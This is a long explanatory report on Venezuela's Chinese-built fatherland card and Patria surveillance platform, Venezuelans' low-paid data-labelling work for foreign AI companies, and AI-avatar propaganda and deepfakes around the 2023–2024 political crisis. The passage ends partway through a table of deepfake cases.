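# AI propaganda, Chinese-built surveillance and data-labelling work in Venezuela

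## Economic collapse and the ZTE-built identity card, from 2008

Venezuela is an oil-exporting country of about 27 million people on the north coast of South America. Since 2008 its government has bought identity and camera systems from Chinese companies. Many Venezuelans have taken online piecework preparing data for foreign AI companies, and computer-generated news presenters have appeared in videos both for and against the government. An economic collapse contributed to all of this, as did the state's continued control of food, cash and much of the news.

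Hugo Chávez, a former army officer, was president from 1999 until his death in March 2013. He called his programme a socialist revolution and paid for it out of a long oil boom. His chosen successor, Nicolás Maduro, won the presidency the next month. Oil brought in nearly all of Venezuela's export earnings, so when the world price fell by more than half after mid-2014, the state could no longer afford the imports the country depended on. The central bank printed money to fill the gap. By the end of 2017 Venezuela had hyperinflation, food and medicine were scarce, and people were leaving in large numbers.

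People had become so poor that one Mother's Day bonus from the government, worth about $2, was nearly a month's minimum wage. It would buy a carton of eggs. The figures come from Angus Berwick's Reuters investigation of November 2018, reprinted in the Taipei Times and still the main source on the identity card. Berwick also cites a survey by three universities in which nearly 90 percent of residents were getting the government's subsidised food packages. Many households could therefore go without meals if they lost favour with the state.

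The government also tightly controlled broadcasting. It runs the main state channel, Venezolana de Televisión (VTV), and in 2007 Chávez refused to renew the licence of RCTV, a popular private channel that opposed him. Cantv, the state telecommunications company, censors the internet. The government increasingly turned to China for money and equipment. From 2007 Chinese state lenders provided tens of billions of dollars in loans, largely backed by future oil deliveries. Chinese companies followed, including ZTE, a telecommunications manufacturer from Shenzhen whose largest shareholder is a Chinese state company. By 2018 ZTE had more than 100 employees on two floors of a Caracas skyscraper, doing work that Cantv had once done itself.

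### The visit to Shenzhen

In April 2008 Chávez sent officials from the interior and justice ministry to Shenzhen to learn how China's national identity card worked. He did so because millions of Venezuelans lacked the papers they needed to vote or open a bank account, and a 2007 ministry report had described the existing cards as fragile and easy to forge. Chávez had also just suffered his first electoral defeat, in a referendum on scrapping term limits, and was trying to keep his working-class supporters.

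At ZTE's headquarters, executives showed the visitors a more ambitious system. Some cards had RFID chips, radio tags that let a monitor track a card's location, and others had QR codes. Databases behind the cards could combine a person's finances, medical history and voting activity. Anthony Daquin, then the ministry's top adviser on information security, was in the delegation. "What we saw in China changed everything," he told Berwick. His amazement gradually turned to fear because his colleagues "were looking to have citizen control."

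In 2009 Daquin took his worries to officials, including Vladimir Padrino, a general who later became minister of defence. By Daquin's account, six armed men in intelligence-service uniforms met him at his local bakery that November, showed him photographs of his daughter, made him drive out of Caracas, beat him with pistols and demanded $100,000. He paid, and that evening he booked flights to the United States for his family.

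Documents confirm Daquin's post, and people who knew his work confirm his part in the card project. Reuters's interviews with dozens of current and former employees confirmed the outline of how the project began. The account of the assault comes only from Daquin and his brother, and government spokespeople had no comment. The claim that officials in 2008 already wanted control, and not just better identity documents, rests mostly on Daquin's memory ten years later.

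Nobody built the card at that time. Venezuela turned to Cuba, and in June 2008 agreed to pay a Cuban state company $172 million to develop six million RFID cards. After Daquin fled, the contract made no progress.

### From food parcels to a national database

The card that Venezuelans actually carry grew out of a food programme. In 2016, as hunger spread, the government began to distribute subsidised food packages and hired Soltein, a company based in Mexico whose directors were mostly former Cuban state employees, to design an online platform for tracking them. A person who answered Soltein's telephone denied that the firm had worked on the card system. The tracking went well, and officials wanted to know more about the recipients, so they went back to ZTE. This time they ruled out RFID, because location tracking cost too much, and asked for QR codes, which ZTE developed for less than $3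 per account. The government printed the cards. In December 2016, Maduro held up the card, named the *carnet de la patria* (fatherland card), on television and declared that "everybody must get one."

Five months later TeamHDP, a group of anti-Maduro activists, hacked in, took screenshots of user records and deleted the accounts of officials, including Maduro's. Its leader described the hack as "extremely simple". Shortly afterwards Maduro signed a $70 million contract with Cantv and a state bank for "national security" projects, which included a centralised fatherland database and a mobile app to pay for things like the food box. A related contract assigned the database and the app to ZTE. The $70 million covers the whole effort, and ZTE's share is not public. Some of the money was to come from the Venezuela China Joint Fund, a financing programme between the two governments.

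In July 2017 Soltein transferred the data to Cantv, and a dozen ZTE developers in a special unit inside Cantv began to enlarge and secure the database. Cantv manages the system. "ZTE-built" therefore fairly describes the codes, the servers and the rebuilt database, but not the original platform.

Su Qingfeng, the head of ZTE's Venezuelan unit, confirmed to Berwick that ZTE had sold the servers and was developing the payment app. He said the company had broken no Chinese or local law and had no role in how Venezuela collects or uses the data. "We are just developing our market," he said. He declined to answer follow-up questions, the Venezuelan government did not respond, and Cantv's spokeswoman declined to comment. Su's defence is incomplete, because a supplier can leave the collecting to its customer and still make the collection larger and more reliable by placing a team in the customer's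 database unit.

Two independent kinds of evidence about the database's contents agree reasonably well. Employees of the card system described fields for birthdays, family, employment and income, property, medical history, state benefits, social media presence, party membership and whether a person had voted. The hackers' screenshots, which people familiar with the database thought authentic, include home addresses, telephone numbers, attendance at events of the ruling party (the United Socialist Party of Venezuela, or PSUV) and whether someone owned a pet.

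### How registration turns into leverage

The government's hold over people comes from a sequence of steps that starts with enrolment, rather than from the data alone. Cardholders and local human rights groups told Berwick that administrators ask about income, political activities and social media profiles before they issue a card. At first the government used cash prizes and bonuses to encourage enrolment. Then it announced that Venezuelans would need the card for medicine, pensions, food baskets and subsidised fuel. By 2018, according to government figures, as many as 18 million people had signed up, more than half the population.

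*Watch the Watchers* (Azpúrua and Puyosa, 2026), a study for the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes the Patria System, the online platform that has developed behind the card. Venezuelans use it to register, answer surveys and receive benefits. To stay eligible, they must keep their data up to date and answer questions about their economic situation and what they consume. The government has no transparent criteria for who gets what. This helps it collect data, because people who cannot tell which answers brought them a bonus have a reason to answer every question.

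Some people without the card have reportedly been denied medicine or food. Benito Urrea, a 76-year-old diabetic in Caracas, said that a state doctor had refused him an insulin prescription and called him "right wing" because he had not enrolled. Reuters could not reach the doctor, so the claim rests on Urrea's account alone. A commission led by the opposition lawmaker Mariela Magallanes also reported that the government was denying food boxes to some citizens who had no card. Héctor Navarro, who helped found the PSUV and served as a minister under Chávez, also criticised the scheme, calling it "blackmail".

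The system also reaches people who never registered. According to Azpúrua and Puyosa, much of what Patria collects concerns a user's relations with others:

- members of the household and other close relatives
- friends and acquaintances returning from abroad
- health workers who have treated the user
- the other party to bank transfers
- contacts in communal councils and food distribution
- anyone to whom the user lends a vehicle

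The platform does not check whether any of these people agreed. A woman who has refused the card for years may still be in the database as another person's sister or nurse, or as the borrower of another person's car.

*Reuters Confirms the Carnet de la Patria Is Utterly Evil*, a 2018 opinion piece in Caracas Chronicles, describes how an official could use this data. The official could say "I know your mother needs medicine" and then demand something in return. This is the columnist's inference, not a recorded case, but employees did describe fields for family ties and medical history, the two things such an official would need to know.

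### Red points and the secret ballot

On election days the PSUV sets up kiosks, known as red points, near polling stations. Party staff scan the QR code on a voter's card, or type in the voter's identity details, to add an entry to a party database. The party then calls benefit recipients who have not yet turned up and tells them to vote.

Before the presidential election of May 2018, Maduro promised a "fatherland prize" to those who scanned their cards. Several of them later received a text message thanking them for supporting him. Cardholders and people familiar with the system told Berwick that the prizes never came, though the promise could still have influenced voters before the polls closed. Azpúrua and Puyosa write that voters may get one-off bonuses after an election and that abstainers may lose benefits, so practice may have varied.

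Managers at several government offices told staff to scan their cards and send back photographs of themselves at the polls. After the vote, government offices, including the state bank Banco Bicentenario, sent Cantv lists of employees' names to find out who had voted. Reporters saw a Justice Ministry document that listed state employees who had not voted.

None of this reveals how anyone voted. The QR code points to a person's record, and a scan at the kiosk adds only the fact that the cardholder came by. Voters make their choice inside the polling station, on a machine that belongs to the electoral council, and identify themselves there with the ordinary national identity document. Nobody scans the fatherland card at the machine, so the party has no way to link the kiosk's entry to a ballot. Current and former Cantv employees said that the database records whether a person voted but not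 how, and Azpúrua and Puyosa say that reading a vote through the QR code is not technically feasible. A scan does not even prove that someone voted, since a person could visit the kiosk and go home.

Many Venezuelans nevertheless came to believe that the party could see their vote. Azpúrua and Puyosa accurately describe this belief as a conspiracy theory that spread in 2018, but Berwick's reporting suggests that officials helped spread it. An organiser of a food committee in the city of Barinas said government managers had ordered her and her colleagues to warn recipients that the state could trace their votes. She phrased the warning as "We'll find out if you voted for or against."

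Knowing who voted is of limited use to a ruling party, because an opposition supporter whom it nags to the polls can still vote against it, and a party that pushes everybody to vote may well help its opponents. But if that supporter falsely believes the party can also see their choice, the scan puts pressure on how they vote. The party then gets part of the effect of breaking the secret ballot without breaking it. The belief is also hard to correct, since the people who most need to hear that the ballot is secret depend on the food committee that told them otherwise. No one knows how many votes the belief has changed.

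### The comparison with Chinese "social credit"

American critics of Maduro soon described the card as a copy of a Chinese system. *As Maduro's Grip on Venezuela Slips*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, calls the technology "very similar" to China's social credit system. Berwick is more careful, writing that the technology shown in Shenzhen in 2008 underpinned what later became social credit. Under that system, he writes, citizens with good grades can get discounts on utilities or loans, while bad grades can keep them off public transport or their children out of top schools.

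The comparison with Chinese social credit is partly right. Both systems have the same supplier, and both are meant to hold facts about money, health and politics in one place and to tie rewards to behaviour. But a grade is central to social credit as these writers describe it, and no grade appears among the fields that employees listed or in what Reuters reported of the hackers' screenshots. Venezuelans instead describe decisions left to someone's discretion, such as whether a doctor fills out a prescription, a committee hands over a box or a bonus is paid. The comparison is also weak on the Chinese side, because social credit there never became a single national score for each citizen. It consists mostly of blacklists for people and companies that ignore court judgments or break regulations, together with local pilot schemes, some of which award points.

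The fatherland card has a closer precedent in Venezuela itself. In 2004 the pro-Chávez legislator Luis Tascón put online the names of people who had signed a petition to recall the president, and signers lost state jobs over it. The card continues the old practice of trading public benefits for political loyalty, but with far better record-keeping and a population much less able to refuse.

The card is a database with a barcode, not an AI system. Every step described above needs only a clerk who can look up or add a record, or a query such as "benefit recipients in this district with no scan yet". An internal Cantv presentation from 2017 mentions passing information to ministries to help "generate statistics and take decisions", an ordinary use of a government database. A government could train a predictive model on records like these, and Daquin recalls that after Shenzhen "the new goal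 was big data." Neither Berwick nor Azpúrua and Puyosa report that Venezuela has done this with Patria.

### The Patria System in 2026

By 2026 the card was a smaller part of the system than the Patria apps. Azpúrua and Puyosa list apps that Venezuelans use to receive benefits, send money, convert cryptocurrency, pay in shops, buy subsidised petrol and sign up for food. One app has also registered people for ruling-party rallies. Patria exchanges data with the national transport institute and the social security institute, so records in one can update records in another. Venezuela has no comprehensive data protection law, and users have no practical way to find out where their information goes.

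Azpúrua and Puyosa also found that the platform's web address, patria.org.ve, is registered to the PSUV rather than a state agency, which they take as proof that party and state have fused. But a domain registration alone shows only who controls the address, not who can read the database behind it. The red points are stronger evidence, because party staff there openly use a state welfare card to fill in a party list. In January 2026 American forces removed Maduro, who had introduced Patria, but the platform kept running under the acting president, Delcy Rodríguez.

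The platform gained a new use that June, after two earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck the northern coast on the 24th. Padilla (2026) reported for state radio, in *Sistema Patria activa registro para afectados por sismos*, that two days later Patria users could fill in a form on whether they and their families were safe or injured and what had happened to their homes. Payments of an emergency bonus began the same day. Chacon (2026), in *Inicia censo de comercios afectados por terremotos en el Sistema Patria*, described a parallel census of damaged businesses. Health workers, police and soldiers who had lost their homes also had to apply for housing through Patria, and according to CiudadCCS's *Sistema Patria activa plan de vivienda post-sismos* (2026) the authorities would check their answers against the staff records of two ministries.

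Rodríguez then announced a fingerprint recognition system for the temporary camps. *Implementan sistema de control biométrico en campamentos provisionales para garantizar atención integral* (Padilla, 2026) presents it as a way of looking after displaced families. A housing census began on 11 July, with fingerprint readers planned for every camp (Corredor, 2026, *Registro Único de Vivienda comienza este sábado para las familias afectadas*). By 7 August it had registered more than 36,000 families. The housing minister, Paola Posani, mentioned both the help of the National Electoral Council and the Patria platform when she described the register to the state news agency (Teixeira, 2026, *Registro Único de Vivienda para afectados por terremotos supera las 36.000 familias*).

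Any government would want these facts after a disaster, and a platform that already reaches most households can get money to them quickly. The announcements show no sign of political sorting, but most come from state media, which would be unlikely to report it. The worry is that at the next election officials will still have a record of which families depend on the state because their house was ruined or a relative was injured.

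The state's record of protecting such files is also discouraging. In late November 2026, the digital rights group VE sin Filtro and other activists warned of an alleged cyberattack on Saime, the national identity service, that included a threat involving biometric data. They also warned of a leak at the science ministry. Officials had made no statement by 30 November, when Runrun.es published *Alertan sobre presunto hackeo al Saime y filtración de datos* (2026).

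## Labelling data for foreign AI companies, from the crisis years to 2026

While the government was tying food and bonuses to the fatherland card, many Venezuelans found an income that did not depend on it by labelling data online for foreign companies. They marked up images, text or sound so that an AI system could learn from them. They worked at home, usually for a few cents a task, through crowdworking platforms, which are websites that split a large job among thousands of freelancers.

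### Why the work went to Venezuela

Much of the demand came from self-driving cars. *Crowdsourced Production of AI Training Data* (Schmidt, 2019), a study for a German trade-union foundation, describes how carmakers began to buy labelled traffic images in bulk from 2017. The simplest label is a box around a vehicle or pedestrian. The most laborious kind assigns every pixel in the image to an object, which can take up to two hours by hand. In mid-2018 Scale AI, a San Francisco company, charged its clients $6.40 for such an image. Two hours of work would have cost $14.50 at the American federal minimum wage, and $2 to $4 at the $1 to $2 an hour that experienced labellers were then earning. The platforms therefore needed software to do part of the work and people who would accept very low pay for the rest.

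Unlike many other poor countries, Venezuela had a large educated middle class with computers and internet connections, and hyperinflation destroyed its wages just as data-labelling platforms were expanding. *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work* (Posada, 2022) found that many labellers used "Canaima" laptops that the government had given to schoolchildren and teachers in better years. The platforms also paid in dollars. Melba, who had retired from the state oil company, told Posada that her monthly pension was worth about $1, which was not enough to buy half a dozen eggs.

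For some people the work soon became a full-time job. *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (2018) surveyed users of the platform CrowdFlower twice and found that the share of Venezuelan users who spent more than 40 hours a week on the site rose from 9.6 to 19.5 percent, the largest change among the ten countries it compared.

### One job on Remotasks

The people who label data for Scale AI's clients never meet those clients. They work through Remotasks, a separate website that Scale launched in 2017. The fullest account of Remotasks is *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022), an MIT Technology Review investigation by Karen Hao and Andrea Paola Hernández that drew on Scale's training materials.

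A carmaker might send Scale several hours of street video. For some jobs, Scale's own AI first produces preliminary labels. Scale then posts them to Remotasks, where one worker corrects errors, such as a box that cuts off half a car, and a second worker reviews the result. For other jobs, Scale sends the raw data straight to the workers. Each worker's pay depends on both speed and accuracy, so a worker can lose money by checking an image carefully or by hurrying.

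Posada describes further controls on three platforms, which he gives pseudonyms. Workers had to pass an unpaid exam before they could start some tasks. The companies also mixed in items the client had already labelled, and their software banned workers whose answers differed. A worker who lost the whole account also lost any money still in it.

The reporters opened a Remotasks account in Venezuela to test what workers had told them. They found pages of technical instructions and a timer, and three mistakes seemed to send them back to the start. Hernández worked for two hours, completing a tutorial and 20 tasks at a penny each, and earned 11 cents. The article does not explain why she didn't receive the full 20 cents. Matt Park, a senior vice president at Scale, said workers in Venezuela averaged a little more than 90 cents an hour. Park's figure is probably closer to normal pay, at least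 for people who could find tasks, because a beginner's first two hours are a poor guide to what a practised worker earns.

### Remotasks Plus

Scale first looked for workers in the Philippines and Kenya. In 2019 it began recruiting aggressively in Venezuela, using referral codes and social media advertising. Later that year Uber bought Mighty AI, which ran a rival platform called Spare5, and restricted access to the platform. Many Spare5 labellers moved to Scale's Remotasks. In early 2020 Scale invited Venezuelans to join Remotasks Plus, which offered training, bonuses and a minimum hourly wage.

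Workers soon complained that the system undercounted their hours. After a few months, Scale stopped paying for time beyond 60 hours a week. It cut bonuses at the start of 2021 and closed the programme that April, telling workers it had been an experiment. Many say they never got their last payment, and one showed the reporters screenshots of an eight-month dispute. Park replied that company records showed no outstanding payments. Ricardo Huggines, a former computer engineer, said Scale had removed him for complaining too much. Park said the company investigated all complaints and might revoke access for reasons such as consistently poor work, fraud or spam.

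*How do platforms pay data workers?* by Posada, Quijano and Tubaro offers better evidence than either side's word because it draws on Remotasks' own records of hours, quality scores, bonuses and payments for every Venezuelan in the programme. Membership grew steadily through 2020, and many people made the programme their main source of income, although a small group did most of the work. The records support some of the complaints, showing that Scale had no clear criteria for awarding bonuses, imposing sanctions or adding hours. Participation fell in 2021, partly because conditions had got worse. These findings do not establish whether Scale still owes money to a particular worker.

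### Oskarina Fuentes and Appen

Oskarina Fuentes Anaya joined Appen, an Australian labelling company, while she was studying oil and gas engineering in Venezuela. At first she saved $10 to $15 a week. When she graduated, the salary she was offered no longer covered basic living costs, and in early 2019 she moved to Colombia. After she was diagnosed with acute diabetes, she worked for Appen full time from home and for a while averaged $70 a week.

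Then tasks became scarcer. By 2022, MIT Technology Review reported, she was making $6 to $8 in some weeks, less than the $10 minimum for a withdrawal. Occasionally a task paid $300 for a few hours' work. She once missed out on $100 because she was out for a walk, and afterwards walked only at weekends. She slept with an alarm that sounded whenever a task arrived.

Appen also suspended Fuentes's account for "dishonest answers". Customer service agreed that this was an administrative error, but she had to plead for months, using Google Translate to write in English, before she got the account back. Christina Golden, a spokeswoman, said Appen received thousands of requests a day and paid above the minimum wage. Golden also said the company could punish Fuentes if the article named one of its clients. Fuentes was still grateful to Appen, and told the reporters, "I've survived because of this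 platform".

### The 200,000 and 75 percent figures

Two figures from Schmidt appear in almost everything written on this subject, though neither is a count of workers. In MIT Technology Review's version, an estimated 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with the platforms Spare5 and Hive Micro by mid-2018, and made up 75 percent of each workforce.

Schmidt took the 75 percent from Alexa, an Amazon service that estimated where a website's visitors came from. Spare5 and Hive had separate sites for workers and clients, so he used visitors to the workers' sites to stand in for the workforce. Venezuela's share of those visitors was around 75 percent at Spare5 throughout 2018, and rose from 55 to 75 percent at Hive during the year. Böckler Impuls' *Wer den Algorithmus füttert* (2019), the foundation's summary of the study, correctly labels its chart as showing visitors, but Schmidt writes "workforce",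 and later writers copied the word.

The figure of 200,000 is Schmidt's own estimate. Hive's chief executive had told him that its crowd grew from 100,000 to 300,000 in the first half of 2018. Since Spare5 was growing too, Schmidt concluded that at least 200,000 Venezuelans "must have been in search of work" on the two sites. As a rough check, 55 to 75 percent of Hive's 300,000 would be 165,000 to 225,000 accounts, so the estimate is plausible as a count of registrations. It is much less reliable as a count of people with work, because job seekers moved back and forth between the two sites, and Posada found workers with several accounts and whole families sharing one.

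Later articles applied the figures to other companies. Global Voices' *Latin America* (2024) quotes them for platforms "like" Spare5 and Hive Micro, which suggests a wider group than Schmidt measured. Rest of World's *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them* (2025) applies the 75 percent to "companies like Mighty AI and Scale AI". The figure is correct for Mighty AI, which owned Spare5, but not for Scale. In 2018, before Scale began its Venezuelan campaign, its platform Remotasks drew 31 percent of its visitors from the Philippines and 31 percent from India.

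### Earnings, and help from other workers

Rest of World puts the pay at 5 to 25 cents a task. Two years earlier, the Spanish newspaper El País had reported that Fuentes made $200 to $300 a month from Appen and similar sites, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Venezuelan migrants paid incredibly low wages to train generative AI algorithms*. If both figures applied at the same time, she would have had to complete between 800 tasks a month ($200 at 25 cents each) and 6,000 ($300 at 5 cents each). That is 27 to 200 tasks a day, every day of the month, in addition to the hours she spent waiting for them.

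Most workers earned less than Fuentes. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 214 Venezuelans, conducted in 2021 and 2022 mainly through the platform Microworkers, and compares them with workers in Argentina and Brazil.

| | Venezuela | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data work is the main source of income | 75% | 31% | 34% |
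| Average monthly earnings from it | $70 | $83 | $112 |
| Spend the earnings mostly on necessities | 68% | 20% | 34% |
| Have a university degree | 63% | 41% | 43% |

The Venezuelans earned the least from the work, though they depended on it the most. Their degrees were often in engineering or computing, and Tubaro and colleagues describe a "virtual brain drain", in which engineers stay in the country but spend their days on tasks that hardly use their training. No survey of data workers can be representative, because nobody knows how many there are or who they are. People on Appen or Remotasks may have earned more.

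Posada's study explains how people managed on so little. He recruited through eleven online workers' groups and interviewed 38 people, most of them in Venezuela, between February and August 2021. None of the interviewees lived alone. In one family the parents worked "full time" on two computers, and the older children took over while lunch was cooking. In other homes a wife, aunt or mother-in-law did the housework so that someone else could keep working.

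Online groups did much of what an employer normally does. Members wrote Spanish guides to instructions that came only in English, and ran bots that sounded an alert when a task appeared. Some groups charged $3 to $5 a month and checked each applicant's identity number and address on the National Electoral Council's website. The checks mattered because members had to sell their digital dollars to private traders for bolívares, and scams were common.

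Members of Fuentes's group noticed that Appen showed them different tasks, so whoever received one sent its link to the rest, and anyone who clicked in time could do the work and get paid. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) describes a platform that limited Venezuelans to 10 percent of the tasks in international projects, partly because it considered their work unsatisfactory. The paper says some workers wrote scripts to get around the quota, or used VPNs, which disguise a computer's location, to appear to be in another country.

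Torres Cierpe and Tubaro (2025), in *Uninvited Protagonists*, combine survey data with interviews and sort such practices into resilience, reworking and resistance. Roughly, resilience means getting by, reworking means bending the system to get better terms, and resistance means challenging it openly. They find all three, but less resistance than the others. Posada's interviews suggest that this is because workers depended too heavily on the income. When one platform closed its hourly programme, workers on Facebook proposed a strike, but it never took place for that reason.

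Posada found his interviewees mostly through workers' groups, so his sample probably overrepresents well-connected workers. But Tubaro and colleagues, who recruited through the platforms, also found that Venezuelans were more likely than any other nationality in their sample to join such groups.

### Exploitation, or the best income available?

Critics argue that AI companies took advantage of a disaster. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's commentary *Venezuela* compares them with oil multinationals that profit from work with "little pay, security, or long-term opportunity". The usual reply is that workers chose these jobs because their other options were worse.

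There is good evidence for the reply. The three Venezuelans whom Schmidt interviewed made $20 to $50 a week on Spare5, and their neighbours thought them fairly well off. They said they enjoyed the work and were teaching it to friends and relatives, though they knew that more workers would push pay down. Spare5 had recommended most of Schmidt's interviewees as especially successful, so they were not typical. But Fuentes, who had no such connection to the company and had good reason to be angry, was also grateful.

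Labelling was not obviously better than an ordinary private-sector job for someone who could get one. Tubaro and colleagues put the average Venezuelan wage at $138 a month, about twice what their respondents made from data work, though the two figures may not cover the same months and many pensioners and public employees got far less. Labelling was the best option mainly for people who could not get a private-sector job or had to stay at home.

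Even where labelling was the best option, that justifies only the low rate. If a platform had paid German wages, its clients would probably have gone elsewhere and the Venezuelans would have had nothing. The lack of better options does not excuse keeping a worker's unpaid balance when closing an account, or promising an hourly wage and then failing to count the hours. The platforms could have corrected both at little cost, and Venezuelan labour would still have been very cheap.

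The companies have a fair point about fraud. Workers bought and sold accounts and disguised where they were, and clients training a car's software want accuracy of 99 percent or more. That justifies suspending some people, but not banning them without a reason or any right of appeal, as the platforms in Posada's study did, or taking months to undo an admitted error, as Appen did with Fuentes. The charge of exploitation is most convincing here, because workers had no alternative but to put up with this treatment.

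### Fewer tasks in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Fuentes had been tagging data for ten years. When alerts came from a WhatsApp group called "Task Hunters", she rushed to her computer to choose a film's genre, solve a maths problem or decide whether an image was AI-generated. "Every year, there have been fewer tasks," she told Rest of World. She could wait days, weeks or months for one.

Rest of World, citing workers and researchers, blames generative AI. This explanation makes sense, because Scale was already using AI for the first round of labels before 2022, and better models leave fewer errors for people to correct. Simple jobs like sorting photographs or tagging short texts are the easiest to automate entirely.

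But AI is unlikely to be the only cause. Appen's queue began to shrink in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out, because the pandemic brought in so many new workers. Appen also lost Google, one of its largest customers, in early 2024. Scale had turned to Africa and Asia for recruits, and by 2022 Venezuela's share of logins to Remotasks was falling. The platforms do not publish how many tasks they send to each country, so outsiders cannot tell how much each cause contributed to the decline.

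AI companies still pay for human data despite the decline. The platform executives Schmidt interviewed in 2018 all expected demand to grow, and in June 2025 Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI. Much of the newer work involves writing and grading difficult answers in fields like law or programming. Many Venezuelan labellers have the education for some of this work, but they often lack the English.

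Of the four platforms, only Spare5 is clearly closed to Venezuelans, who lost access after Uber bought it in 2019. Remotasks still accepted an account from Venezuela when the reporters tested it for their 2022 article. Fuentes was using Hive Micro in 2023 and Appen in 2025, but she lives in Colombia, so her experience does not show that people in Venezuela can use them. It is unclear whether any of the three still takes workers in Venezuela in late 2026. Even if they can register, new workers might find little to do, since people who joined Appen after the rush of 2020 found almost no entry-level tasks.

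## AI presenters and deepfakes, 2023 to 2026

Venezuelans had been preparing data for foreign AI companies for years before AI-made media became an issue in their own politics. In February 2023, two videos edited to look like news reports began to appear as advertisements on YouTube. They came from a channel called House of News en Español, whose AI-generated presenters spoke English with American accents and told viewers that Venezuela was doing much better than they had heard.

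### House of News

"Noah" and "Daren" were AI avatars, computer-generated presenters that speak any script typed into them. Whoever ran the channel had picked them from the catalogue of Synthesia, a London company. According to El País' *They're not TV anchors, they're avatars* (2023), Synthesia pays actors for the use of their images and had by then made about a hundred "digital twins" of them. A customer chooses one, types a script and picks a language and accent. The software then generates the speech and a video of the actor's face with matching lip movements. A subscription cost a few dollars a month, and according to a Financial Times article in The Irish Times, a video could be ready within ten minutes.

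Noah said the economy was not "really destroyed", because Venezuelans had filled the hotels and beaches over carnival. Daren reported that the Caribbean Series, a baseball tournament just held in Caracas, had brought in $10 million from tickets and $7 million from food. AFP's *Venezuela, China, Biden and extraterrestrials* points out that no official figures existed. A third avatar, "Emma", accused the opposition's former interim government of mismanaging $152 million.

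The clips spread from YouTube to TikTok, and then VTV, the main state channel, showed them. After the baseball report, VTV presenter Barry Cartaya told viewers that people were discussing the numbers "in the United States and a large part of Latin America." This explains why the avatars spoke English, since many Venezuelans distrust VTV but might believe a foreign reporter. María Virginia Marín, who heads ProBox, a group that tracks political campaigns on social media, told the Financial Times that such a report could make people wonder whether the prosperity was real and they were missing out on it.

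Synthesia already prohibited political content and said it screened its clients, but its screening missed this one. After an employee came across a House of News video on Twitter, Synthesia banned the client and reported the channel to YouTube, which removed it. The Financial Times reported that YouTube suspended five accounts in all for sharing pro-government misinformation. Synthesia also banned all news-style videos, introduced a digital watermark and promised stricter reviews. It could have done this sooner, since Semafor's *AI avatars are spreading pro-Venezuela propaganda* (2023) lists two earlier cases, a pro-Chinese channel called Wolf News and a set of videos supporting Burkina Faso's military rulers.

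### Who made the videos, and who broadcast them

The state broadcast House of News, but nobody has shown that the state made it. Maduro mocked the idea, saying "It is not artificial intelligence, it is popular intelligence" and doing an impression of a robot.

Nisos' *Venezuelan Marketing Specialist Behind AI-Generated Journalists Linked to Known Disinformation Network* (2023) is the only detailed attempt to identify the operator. Nisos, an American security company, named Pablo Jose Navas, a marketing specialist and video blogger, as the likely operator. Its best evidence is a video about the baseball tournament that Navas posted on his own accounts. A House of News report published several days later had the same wording and sales figures, and similar footage, though somebody else could have copied the script because Navas' video was public. The weaker evidence is that Navas and the channel's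 administrator were both in Venezuela, that he had talked about using AI to create characters for a series, and that Nisos thought a logo he had designed resembled the channel's. The Nisos post includes no response from him.

Nisos found no direct tie between the channel and the government, but it found that Navas's employer had held at least three contracts with a state mining group, and that Navas and a former social media director at the communications ministry followed each other online. The Venezuelan state is such a large customer that many people in marketing probably have similar connections.

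Cazadores de Fake News, a Venezuelan fact-checking group that analysed the videos, nevertheless warned of a state-sponsored campaign. The VTV broadcast partly supports this, because a state channel aired invented figures and its presenter vouched for them. It does not show who wrote the scripts or paid for the advertisements.

The avatars that followed were easier to attribute. Within weeks Maduro introduced "Sira", an AI presenter, on his own programme, where it became a regular feature. Caracas Chronicles' *Machine Learning From the Revolution* (2023) also mentions "Venezia" and "Simón", which read good news about the economy on Venezuela News, a propaganda site. ProBox responded with its own avatar, "Boti", to introduce a report on disinformation.

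Avatars were a small addition to a much larger operation that relied on people and simple bots. El País reported that the communications ministry posted a hashtag every morning for paid users and automated accounts to spread. The users received bonuses through the Patria System, then about $3 to $5 a week. ProBox counted more than ten million pro-government messages in one week that February and judged 96.5 percent of them manipulated. House of News got hundreds of thousands of views on YouTube, an unknown share of them through advertising, but Nisos concluded that it never had much influence.

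### The disputed election of July 2024

Héctor Mazarri of Cazadores de Fake News predicted in 2023 that cloned voices would come next, and they appeared around the presidential election of 28 July 2024.

María Corina Machado won the opposition's primary with more than 90 percent of the vote, but the authorities had barred her from running, so the opposition ran Edmundo González, a former diplomat. Shortly after midnight on election night, the National Electoral Council declared that Maduro had won by 51.2 percent to 44.2. It published no results for individual polling stations and blamed a cyberattack, without giving evidence of one.

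The opposition could challenge this because every voting machine prints a tally sheet when the polls close, and the parties' agents get copies. Opposition agents and volunteers collected the sheets from more than 80 percent of the machines and put them online. The sheets showed González with 67.1 percent of the vote and Maduro with 30.4. The council had invited the Carter Center, an American organisation, to observe the election. The Center's final report, *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela*, found the data accurate and the sheets' security features in place, and concluded that the election "cannot be considered democratic."

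The government called the sheets forgeries, also without evidence. The voting machines also print a paper receipt for each voter, so the council could have exposed a forged sheet by counting the receipts in the box. Instead it cancelled three audits due after the vote. Kronick (2024), in *Sobre la validez del conteo de votos publicado por la oposición venezolana*, argues that the sheets and receipts together essentially rule out forgery by the opposition.

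Protests broke out across the country. By early September at least 27 people had died and the authorities had made about 2,400 arrests, according to Reuters' *Venezuela's newest news agency says AI anchors protect reporters amid government crackdown* (2024).

### Deepfakes in the campaign and its aftermath

A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered media that shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. Many of the Venezuelan examples appear in *El uso de la inteligencia artificial en las desinformaciones del 2024* (2025), in which the Argentine fact-checking organisation Chequeado pooled the findings of eleven groups, including the Venezuelan site Cotejo. Others are in Cazadores de Fake News' *Logbook of Lies, Rumors, and Hoaxes Targeting María Corina Machado* (2025). The table gives the main cases from these and other fact-checks.

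| When (2024) | What the fake appeared to show | Form |
|---|---|---|
| May | González and Juan Guaidó, the former interim president, discussing American involvement in the campaign | Audio |
| Early August | The defence minister accepting González's victory | Audio |
| Early August | Maduro ordering the killing of protesters | False audio over a real video |
| After the vote | Maduro kissing the Colombian president, Gustavo Petro | Video |
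| September | Machado criticising a kiss between Maduro and a singer, which was also a deepfake | Video |
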